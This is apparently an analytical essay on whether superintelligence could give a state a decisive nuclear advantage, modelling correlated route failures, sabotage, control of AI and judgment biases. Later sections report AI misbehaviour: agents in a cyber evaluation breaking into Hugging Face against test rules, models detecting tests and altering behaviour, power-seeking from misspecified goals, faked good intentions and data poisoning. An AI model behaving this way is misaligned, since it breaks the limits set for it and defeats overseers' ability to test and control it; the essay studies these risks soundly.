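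*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar connection. It lists possible "superweapons", including ways to locate every submarine and mobile launcher and a complete missile shield, and describes superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Faster innovation would help all of these weapons succeed, but if superintelligence sped up innovation less than expected, the prospects for all of them would be worse.

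The AI's own abilities might be uneven. Today's models are strong at programming and weak at visual and physical reasoning, as Pimpale notes, although improvements tend to arrive in many domains together. If the weakness in physical reasoning lasted, it would hold back satellites, interceptors and drones but have little effect on cyberattacks.

Experiments could be a bottleneck even for a perfect designer. Pimpale applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If a ten-year project included two years of physical tests, an infinitely fast AI that did everything else would cut it to two years, only a fivefold improvement. Interceptors, undersea sensors and drones all need trials, so they would run into this limit at around the same time. Pimpale assumes that people run the experiments. Robots could run many of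 them faster and in parallel, but they would still have to wait for winter to test how a sensor copes with winter seas.

Pimpale considers radar satellites both for detecting submarine wakes and for tracking mobile launchers. A rival that learned to jam or deceive those satellites would interfere with both searches.

A shared network can help a disarming strike, though, because the attacker needs both searches to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the network has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each search has an independent 80% chance of success, and if it doesn't, both fail. Each search then has a 40% chance overall, and the chance that both succeed is 32%. Two unrelated searches with the same 40% chance would both succeed only 16% of the time.

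### What an attacker can't rehearse

An attacker can practise some of its tasks on the real target. The US Navy, for example, followed Soviet submarines for years and learned how well it could track them. But an attacker cannot practise destroying a rival's submarines or shutting down its command network, let alone carrying out all these tasks at once. It can test missile defences, but only on imitations of the rival's missiles and decoys.

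These tests are only as reliable as the attacker's knowledge of its rival. If the attacker's intelligence agencies have missed a group of launchers, the search will look complete when it isn't, the strike will have too few weapons, and the shield will face more missiles than its designers expected. Good results in every exercise wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each exercise would use the same incomplete count of launchers.

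Lalwani told 80,000 Hours she doubts that a president would accept without question that an AI system knows with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have more reason to doubt it if the same AI had designed the sensors, interpreted their data and simulated the Chinese response, since one flaw could then affect all three. If the AI was out of its owner's control, he would have little reason to trust any of its assurances.

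The testing problem is least severe for gradual coercion, because the leading state sees how its rival reacts to each demand, even if those reactions don't reliably predict later ones.

### The rival's own AI

All the routes depend on a gap between the leader's AI and the rival's. Pimpale thinks the size of this gap matters more than AI's absolute capability. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months and isn't sure which country will be ahead in the 2030s. He also thinks a lead could reinforce itself once AI contributes to its own development.

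The gap could also close quickly. Pimpale describes how research secrets leak as people move between companies, and how a developer can train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude. Someone who stole the leader's model would not need to train one.

Each of these would weaken many routes at once. A rival with comparable AI, for example, could find the flaws in its own networks first, design better decoys and give its leaders advice they trust when someone tries to manipulate them.

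In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney argues that China might not be able to compete even with the same models, because it has fewer advanced chips. The leader could run far more copies of a model and set them to work on every route, so stolen software would remove only part of the gap.

### One response that blocks several routes

A single decision by the rival can make many tasks harder. For example, if the rival raised its alert level, it would disperse the forces that the attacker in Pimpale's peacetime scenario hoped to catch at their bases.

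Suppose an attacker has an illustrative 80% chance of destroying each of three forces in peacetime and a 40% chance when the rival is on alert, and the two conditions are equally likely. The chance of destroying all three is 51% in peacetime, 6% on alert and 29% on average. An attacker who can see the alert level will wait for peacetime and have the 51% chance. A common cause of failure, such as the alert level, therefore does less harm to an attacker who can observe it in advance. A rival that expected such an attack could stay on high alert permanently, but that would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

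Larger arsenals make a complete strike harder and a shield more expensive, but they don't protect the chain of command. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as "doubling down on deterrence rather than cooperation", and notes that France announced an increase in its arsenal in March. Pimpale thinks a build-up works best early, before automation makes the leader's satellites and interceptors cheap.

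Delegated or automatic launch protects against a different group of routes: killing the leaders, cutting their communications or persuading them not to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib add a more extreme possibility, in which a weaker state threatens everyone with nuclear winter by saying it will detonate a hidden stockpile where it is stored rather than let a rival destroy it. Missile defences could not prevent this, because the state would not launch any missiles.

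Threats of this kind might work, but Pimpale expects fierce opposition to them at home and from third countries, which would have everything to lose. Automatic launch also faces a political obstacle, because China and the United States affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). A government that feared losing its whole deterrent might not feel bound by that commitment.

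Pimpale thinks none of these counters would be certain to work against an arbitrarily superior opponent, but that they can delay a strike or make it much less likely while the gap is small. The rival's counters are therefore linked to its own AI, since both work best when the gap is small.

### Sabotage of the leader's AI

A rival could also attack the AI project that gives a state its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will not wait for another country to build superintelligence, because it would endanger them whether or not its owner kept control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project.

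They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions, starting with espionage, then covert sabotage (such as interfering with a model's training), open cyberattacks on data centres, physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They consider physical attacks unlikely to be necessary. They argue that moving a project underground would protect it only partly, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still compromise it.

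According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project intolerable. The leading state therefore needs every rival to either hold back or fail. If, for illustration, three rivals each had an independent 30% chance of stopping the project, it would survive only about 34% of the time. If it were stopped, every route that relied on it would fail too.

Whether MAIM would work is controversial. Delaney collects the main objections and the replies to them:

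- AI improves gradually, so no obvious red line tells a rival when to act, and the leader could advance in small steps. The reply is that vague threats can still deter, and that mild sabotage would show where the lines are.
- China might fear American retaliation, especially for an attack on American soil. It could begin with cyberattacks, which are already common, and leave time for negotiation.
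- China might prefer to copy American advances and stay close behind. This works only if it has enough chips, and only if the leader doesn't suddenly pull away.
- The United States could spread its training over many sites or harden its data centres. That would be slow and expensive, which might itself give China time to catch up.

Bombing data centres might also come too late. Pimpale points out that destroying them mainly prevents a country from training new models, because running existing ones takes much less computing power. By the time a rival was frightened enough to attack, the leader might already have the AI it needed. Early warning systems couldn't distinguish a conventional missile from a nuclear one, and many American data centres are close to Washington, so a strike on them could be mistaken for a nuclear attack on the capital. Pimpale estimates that combining several kinds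 of cyberattack might delay the leader by several months.

Delaney puts a 70% chance on China expecting American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60% on China then carrying out effective sabotage, and 60% on the United States then backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI by at least six months, which would be a large delay for a country with a seven-month lead. He describes the three premises as largely independent, but the calculation doesn't require that, because each probability assumes the earlier premises hold.

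Rivals are also most likely to sabotage the project in the futures where the routes look most likely to work, since a rival that trusts its deterrent has less reason to take the risk. In the earlier example, there was a 39% chance that at least one of the five routes works. If rivals stop the project half the time in the favourable world and never in the other, the overall chance of sabotage is 20%. Treating sabotage as independent would cut the 39% by a fifth, to 31%, but the correct figure is 19% because sabotage happens only in the favourable world.

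This effect depends on rivals recognising the danger in time. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough could take them by surprise.

### Chinese worries about American AI

In a review the *New York Times* published in November 2026, its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, examined more than 100 recent Chinese studies. His main finding, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), was that Chinese military researchers fear American AI could make China's missiles easier to find and destroy. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

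*中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, relays remarks by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, one of the experts Buckley consulted. Sun says China has to consider whether the United States might rely on AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's ability to retaliate. He treats these as parts of one threat. If AI failed to make the hardware cheap, that would also hold back all three.

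The concern extends beyond the studies Buckley reviewed. SIPRI reported in February 2026 that Chinese experts worry about AI weakening nuclear deterrence, while their country pursues similar capabilities. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes Chinese analysts who think AI could help adversaries find weaknesses in the systems that support nuclear forces. That would threaten command networks even if every missile stayed hidden.

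These fears concern the future and don't establish that the routes would work. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) makes this point about Buckley's review, which doesn't show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles and contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers everywhere also have reasons to study the worst case. But a rival that fears a disarming strike will prepare for one whether or not the fear is justified, which makes surprise less likely.

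China is already making its forces harder to destroy. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026, according to Stanciuc. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the country's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Xi Jinping began this expansion about ten years ago, so AI can't have prompted it. Zhang finds that China has long sized its nuclear force according to whom its leaders see as the main adversary. The extra weapons still make an AI-enabled strike harder.

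### Routes with less in common

Supporters of a disjunctive argument can reply that the routes are more varied than this suggests. Seawater absorbs the signals that would reveal a submarine, but it doesn't affect whether propaganda can change a leader's mind. Different organisations also guard different parts of a deterrent and make different mistakes.

The table gives a rough judgement of how badly each common cause would hurt five of the proposed routes:

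| Common cause | Finding submarines | Finding launchers | Missile defence | Disabling command | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware stays expensive | Badly | Badly | Badly | Little | Little |
| Physical experiments stay slow | Badly | Badly | Badly | Partly | Little |
| Rival deceives or jams satellites | Partly | Badly | Partly | Little | Little |
| No full rehearsal | Partly | Partly | Partly | Badly | Partly |
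| Rival enlarges its arsenal | Partly | Badly | Badly | Little | Little |
| Rival delegates or automates launch | Little | Little | Little | Badly | Partly |
| Rival has comparable AI | Badly | Badly | Badly | Badly | Badly |
| Rivals sabotage the leader's AI | Badly | Badly | Badly | Badly | Badly |

Failures can even be negatively correlated, so that the failure of one route makes another more likely to work. A defender has limited money and attention, and what it uses to hide launchers it can't use to protect networks. Some precautions also create new weaknesses. Giving more officers launch authority protects against the death of the leaders, but it gives an influence operation more people to target. Moving launchers out of their garrisons protects them from a strike on known bases, but Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, says in 聯合新聞網's report that China fears AI will let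 the United States hit any weapon as soon as it starts to move.

Suppose, for illustration, that a defender can block only one of two routes, is equally likely to choose either, and leaves the other with a 40% chance of working. Each route then has a 20% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is 40%, compared with 36% if the routes were independent, but the chance that both work is zero. This helps an attacker if either route would be enough alone, but not if both must work as parts of the same disarming strike.

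The five routes probably fall somewhere between full independence and a single common cause of failure. Suppose the three routes that rely most on hardware share one 40% chance of favourable conditions, and the two that rely on information share another. If the two conditions are independent and each route has a 50% chance of working when its condition holds, the chance that at least one route works is about 54%. That is well above the 39% for a single common cause, but it leaves out causes that would hurt both groups. If there were also a 50% chance that the rival's AI or sabotage defeated every route, the total would fall to about 27%.

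## Control of superintelligence as a requirement shared by the routes

A superintelligence might be able to find every submarine and design a perfect missile shield, but a state that couldn't control it would gain nothing from either. Control is therefore a shared requirement, and if a state lacks it, every route that depends on it fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 60% chance of controlling its superintelligence. If it does, each of five independent routes has a 20% chance of working. If it doesn't, none of them works. The chance that at least one route works is then:

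0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 40%

Longer lists can't raise the total above the chance of control, as these invented figures show:

| Number of routes | Control certain | 70% chance of control | 60% chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% | 54% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% | 60% |

When an argument lists many routes to decisive advantage, improving the chance of control raises the overall probability more than adding another route does. If control is 60% likely and each route would then have an independent 20% chance of success, adding an eleventh route to ten would raise the probability of decisive advantage by about one percentage point, while raising the chance of control to 70% would add about nine. With only one route, adding a second would add about ten points, while the same improvement in control would add two.

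The 20% for each route must be its chance of success if the state controls the system. Someone whose 20% already allows for losing control should use 33% (20% ÷ 60%), and five routes then give a 52% chance overall that at least one succeeds.

### What counts as control

Control here means that the state can direct the system toward the state's goals. It is separate from capability, which is what the system could achieve. Lists of routes to decisive advantage are arguments about capability, so even if every route would work, they give no reason to think that the state would be the one to benefit.

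Losing control of a very capable superintelligence could leave a state far worse off than before, whereas building one that is less capable than hoped would leave it roughly where it was. As Katzke and Futerman point out, a system able to overwhelm the armed forces of superpowers would also threaten the country that built it.

They describe two ways of losing control that require no malice in the machine. Developers might specify the wrong goals, or they might specify the right ones and find that training has given the system slightly different ones. Either mistake could be serious because power is useful for pursuing almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent system might seek it whatever its goal is.

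A state can also lose control of the system to its operators. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people running the project, whether in a company or in the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. For illustration, if the operators have an 80% chance of controlling the system, and the state has a 90% chance of controlling the operators if the operators do control it, the state's chance of control is 72%.

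### The Manhattan trap, premise by premise

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that whatever the risk is, it must be higher if superintelligence is decisive than if it isn't. Their reasoning starts from the race advocates' own assumption:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
2. Advantage is relative. The system therefore has to overcome the other advanced AI systems of its day as well as today's armies, and any plausible coalition of them.
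3. Since rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress, a decisive advantage probably requires extremely rapid improvement at around the level of superintelligence. This could happen if AI systems automate AI research and each generation speeds up the next.
4. Rapid improvement makes control harder. Methods that work on one system may fail on a successor that is orders of magnitude more capable, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones.
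5. A race makes the problem worse, because it encourages states to move resources from control to capabilities and to choose quicker but more dangerous designs.

It follows that a state is most likely to lose control of superintelligence in the futures where superintelligence would be decisive.

The third premise is open to challenge. In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman accept that a leader might pull away gradually, through steady returns over a long period. They consider this unlikely because the losing states would see it coming, and because gradual progress tends to spread across borders. Their judgement is reasonable, but a state that kept its secrets well and faced timid rivals might still pull away this way.

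The fourth premise is plausible but untested, since nobody has seen AI improve at anything like that speed. An advocate could answer that fast AI progress would accelerate safety research too. Barnett and Scher take this possibility seriously and want a list of safety projects ready for automated researchers. But developers would have to judge research produced by the systems they were unsure about, and Barnett and Scher expect advanced AI to be able to fake good intentions very convincingly.

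### Fast and slow worlds

The link between speed and control makes it wrong to multiply an average chance of control by an average chance of decisive advantage. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. AI improves slowly in one and fast in the other, and within each world control and power are independent. All the percentages are invented:

| | Slow world | Fast world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
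| The state controls the system | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| The system is powerful enough to be decisive | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 16% | 24% | 20% |
| Powerful enough, but out of control | 4% | 56% | 30% |

Multiplying the averages gives 55% × 50% = 27.5%, but the true chance of both is 20%. The product is too high because the two conditions tend to hold in different futures. A system powerful enough to be decisive exists in 50 of every 100 futures, and the state controls it in only 20 of those. The correct calculation therefore multiplies 50% by the 40% chance of control *given* a decisive system, not by the 55% chance of control overall.

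Cheap satellites would help with both searches in a disarming strike, but speed makes one of the requirements here easier to meet and the other harder.

There are serious doubts about whether the fast world is possible. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that observation alone leaves too many hypotheses about the physical world open, so only experiments can settle them. Anyone who predicts a rapid takeoff through new physical technology therefore has to explain how the AI could finish the necessary experiments quickly enough.

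Suppose this argument lowers the chance of the fast world from 50% to 25%. The chance of a decisive system under the state's control then falls only from 20% to 18%, while the chance of one out of control falls from 30% to 17%. With these numbers, doubts about speed would reassure people worried about losing control more than they would disappoint people hoping to win.

Optimists about control often rely on slow progress. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues the causal steps behind opposing views on AI risk, includes two such arguments. The first is that AI advances gradually, so developers learn more at every stage and can add safeguards as they go. The second is that physical and infrastructural limits will prevent a fast takeover and give society time to respond. Both support a high chance of control only if progress is slow, so a race advocate who expects an intelligence explosion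 can't rely on them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that the risk of catastrophe from racing is the same however large the winner's advantage is. In its model, the outcome for a state is a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the risk should rise with the advantage. The model would then overstate the appeal of racing when the advantage is largest, which is when states are most tempted to race.

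### A danger that past arms races lacked

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers for a state that races. A rival might overtake it, the race might trigger a war, or humanity might lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. A state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control might take that position instead.

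They are sceptical of attempts to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, which they compare to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison supports the race argument on capability, since humans found ways to dominate gorillas that no gorilla could have foreseen. But it weakens the argument on control, because gorillas cannot make humans work for them.

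The case for taking the danger seriously starts with how developers train AI. They reward a system for what it does, but remain largely ignorant of why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. An attack on a nuclear power would be an extremely new situation, which an attacker can't fully rehearse.

The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues think he uses this question to discount the threat from superintelligence, and they reply that a danger that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. The question is at least as much of a problem for race advocates who expect superintelligence to invent weapons we can't imagine, because anyone who knows too little about such a system to fear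 it also knows too little to count on it.

Expert opinion gives only a rough idea of the odds of losing control. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But a system could seek power and fail to get it, so this isn't an estimate of the chance of losing control. The survey is also three years old, and its question covered power-seeking AI in general, not only superintelligence.

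Racing could lower the odds of controlling superintelligence. According to Rendall and colleagues, building AI is faster without regard for safety, so developers in a race gain an advantage by taking less care. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

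Every project that reaches superintelligence must therefore keep control of it, including the ones that come second and third. If three projects get there and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping control, the chance that all three do is only 51%. A winner with a decisive advantage could stop the others before they get there, but in a close race it might not have time.

### Evidence from 2026

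Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the evidence comes from weaker systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and METR, which evaluates advanced AI, published a short independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Rendall and colleagues cite both, along with an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems pursuing a reward knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

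The incident shows that one of the world's leading developers couldn't reliably keep its agents within the limits of a test, which is much easier than controlling a superintelligence in a war. Barnett and Scher suggest learning from such easier cases. For example, if developers can't stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules, they will probably fail to give it more complicated safety properties.

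But the incident doesn't show that the agents had lasting ambitions of their own. Developers also learn from failures, and they might build superintelligence by different methods. The incident is a reason to lower estimates of the chance of controlling superintelligence, though probably not by much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that control of superintelligence is either easy, with an 80% chance of success, or hard, with a 40% chance, and that the two are equally likely. The overall chance of control is then 60%. If an incident like the one in July is twice as likely when control is hard as when it is easy, learning of such an incident lowers the overall chance to 53%.

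Good test results are weaker evidence of control than they appear. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Their sources include OpenAI's system card (a published account of a model's abilities and risks) for GPT-6 Astra. A model that detects a test may pass it whether or not its developers could control a stronger successor.

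In the same example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing a safety test if control is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. A pass raises the overall chance of control from 60% to just 61%. A test that models couldn't recognise would separate the two cases more clearly. Even then, a pass would be evidence about that model, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that the same methods would work on a far more capable one.

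### Spending a lead on safety

Some advocates treat the difficulty of control as a reason to race. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead would let a state use part of it for safety. The state could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or devote a large fraction of its computing power to safety research. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this but a two-month lead would leave no margin, so he agrees that a close race is extremely dangerous.

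Whether a pause helps depends on the size of the lead. In the invented fast world, the state has a 30% chance of control and an 80% chance of a decisive system, so the chance of both is 24%. Suppose a six-month pause would raise the chance of control to 60%. A state with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, and if its chance of a decisive system fell only to 70%, the chance of both would rise to 42%. A state with a seven-month lead would be one month ahead, and if its chance of a decisive system fell to 20%, the chance of both would fall to 12%.

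Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by seven months. Aschenbrenner would want to lengthen that lead by securing the laboratories against theft, which might work. But his claim that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion makes his claim about safety harder to sustain, because the more valuable each month is, the more a state gives up by spending six of them on safety.

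Rendall and colleagues doubt that the winner would use its lead this way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the goals its developers intended. Aschenbrenner also expects the United States to use its lead to establish international safety rules, by offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits once it is clear that America will win. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear how this would work, since Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

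A lead can still help with safety because a state that is ahead, unlike one that is behind, can slow down without immediately losing. But the advocate has to account for the chance that the leader actually slows down, and must not count the same months twice, once as time for safety research and again as military advantage.

### Control by degrees

Control may also come in degrees. A state that could not trust a superintelligence to command its forces might still get useful work from it under close supervision. Engineers could test an AI-designed interceptor without knowing the AI's goals. Barnett and Scher raise a version of this idea when they ask whether a project's safety plan could rely on catching bad behaviour instead of building a superintelligence that reliably shares its developers' goals.

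Partial control would loosen the cap that the control requirement places on the chance of decisive advantage. Suppose the state has a 40% chance of full control, a 30% chance of partial control and a 30% chance of none. Full control makes all five routes available, each with an independent 20% chance of working. Partial control makes only two available, because people can't check the AI's work on the other three. The state's overall chance of decisive advantage is then 38%. Treating partial control as no control would give 27%, and treating it as full control would give 47%.

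How much this helps depends on how well people can check the AI's work. They can test an interceptor by firing it at a target, but they have no comparable test for an AI's claim that it has found every Chinese submarine, or for its advice on how much a Russian leader will concede. Some of the routes that are hardest to check, such as persuasion, are also among those that depend least on expensive hardware.

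Supervision would also have to keep working. Rendall and colleagues note that a system that starts out with the right goals might not keep them, especially if it has to compete with powerful systems that have the wrong ones. As an illustration, a state with a 95% chance of keeping control in each year of a five-year military build-up would have a 77% chance of keeping it throughout.

### Routes that need no superintelligence

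The strongest reply to the cap is that some routes might not require superintelligence. In Pimpale's scenario for a disarming strike, the leading AI systems are "not necessarily superintelligent". They can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming, work around the clock and coordinate easily with one another. They make military hardware cheaper, but people still run the experiments and build the weapons.

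Such a state would have no superintelligence to control. Barnett and Scher, who oppose racing, likewise say it may be much safer to aim at a specific strategic capability than to build superintelligence and hope that it finds one. A project with a narrower aim could keep its AI weaker. Barnett and Scher also suggest that merely replacing human workers with AI might give a state an economic lead that it could turn into stable control.

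AI weaker than superintelligence still has to be reliable. Pimpale describes how a rival could plant bad training material with a company that supplies AI developers. The model might then learn subtly wrong methods in a specialised field, such as laser development, where few people at an AI company would notice. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face is also more direct evidence about weaker AI than about superintelligence, because weaker AI is closer to existing systems. Pimpale mentions the risk of losing control but mostly sets it aside because his analysis is purely military.

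Pimpale's scenario is much slower than Aschenbrenner's, in which a superintelligence might be decisive even before its owner had deployed it widely. Pimpale sets the strike between 2032 and 2038, and it would still take two to five years to prepare, which would give rivals more time to respond.

It also yields a much smaller advantage. Aschenbrenner expects "complete dominance" and weapons nobody can yet imagine. Pimpale expects a state to make known technologies affordable in time to use them, and accepts that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable. Aschenbrenner's confidence that there would be no contest therefore doesn't carry over to Pimpale's scenario, which needs its own estimate, probably a lower one.

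Suppose that one of the five routes described at the start works without superintelligence, and that its chance is still 20%. The total appears to rise from 40% to 48%. The extra eight points all come from futures in which the state would have failed to control a superintelligence. They count only if the state doesn't build one in those futures, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably ruin this route along with the rest.

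A state that always stops short of superintelligence has only the one route, with a 20% chance of decisive advantage. A state that always goes ahead has a 40% chance of decisive advantage and a 40% chance of losing control. To reach a 48% chance of decisive advantage, a state would have to know beforehand whether it could control a superintelligence, and go ahead only if it could. Barnett and Scher say research is still needed on how a national project could recognise that its strategy is too dangerous. Even if a state recognised the danger, stopping would be difficult. Pimpale expects AI to speed up its own development, and a state whose lead was growing would therefore have a strong incentive to continue.

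## Estimating the probability of the whole argument

To estimate the chance of decisive advantage, an analyst has to combine the probabilities of the routes with those of control, a sufficient lead and sabotage. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are judgements, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge the same problem differently depending on how it is presented. The presentation can therefore make an argument look stronger or weaker than it is.

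### Judging "all" and "at least one"

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. She used three kinds of event:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, a 50% chance;
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, a 48% chance;
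- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, a 52% chance.

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven. In both comparisons they chose the less likely event. The chances in each pair differed by only two percentage points, so the experiment shows the direction of the error better than its size.

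Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring. People start from the number in front of them, here 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

People judging the race argument can make both of the errors Bar-Hillel identified. A disarming strike with six requirements, each 80% likely to be met, may sound about 80% likely to succeed, but its chance is 26% if the requirements are independent. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each may sound about 20% likely to work, but the chance that at least one works is 67%. Readers who rely on intuition will therefore tend to overestimate a disarming strike's chance of success and underestimate the chance that at least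 one of several real alternatives works. The race argument contains both structures, so telling which error is larger requires a calculation.

### Missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a diagram leaves out. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. The researchers asked two other groups to do the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches, and warned all three groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

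The researchers gave the results in a later chapter, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*. The "should be" column adds up what people with the full tree gave to "other" and to the missing branches:

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
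| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, but Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", compared with 16% for the students. However, the groups of mechanics were small, and even the mechanics overlooked more than half of the missing probability. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

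Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect: people may not think of the missing causes, may find the categories ambiguous, or may trust the tree to be complete. Any of these could also affect someone reading a strategist's list.

Aschenbrenner's paragraph on nuclear deterrence, for example, lists ways the attacker could succeed but not ways the defender could still retaliate. A reader may therefore underestimate the chance of retaliation. An essay that described only how hard it is to find submarines would mislead readers in the opposite direction, because it would omit the attacker's other options.

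### Longer lists look more likely

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation for results like these, which is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" therefore seems more likely than "a natural cause", although the two mean the same thing. Dividing an event into its parts raises its judged probability, and dividing up the alternatives lowers it.

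To test whether people simply take the question as a hint, assuming that nobody would mention an unlikely cause, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Experts make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the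 above" on the shorter list.

In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. With only two outcomes, where medical students estimated either the patient's chance of surviving his stay in hospital or his chance of dying there, the averages added up to 99%.

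More detail doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. In the heart attack case, every group of doctors estimated a higher probability for its outcome than the medical literature reports. The fault-tree study compared groups with one another, not with records of real breakdowns, so it shows that people overlook missing branches but can't show which tree led to the most accurate estimates.

Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple cure, but they recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For the race argument, this means comparing the list of sensors, drones and interceptors with an equally specific list of ways a deterrent could survive. For example, one submarine might escape detection, a few missiles might leave their silos in time, or a state might have smuggled a weapon into its rival's territory.

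### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the opposite warning in a 2016 post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He argued that anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into many stages and multiplying cautious probabilities for each. His main example was "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six hurdles. With an even chance of clearing each hurdle, Trump would have had less than a 2% chance of the nomination, but he won it.

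Yudkowsky describes three errors:

- **Failing to update.** Each stage needs a probability that assumes all the earlier ones succeeded. Most people don't update enough when they imagine this. A candidate who has survived four hurdles is probably stronger than he seemed at the start.
- **Treating optional stages as required.** There may be ways around a stage.
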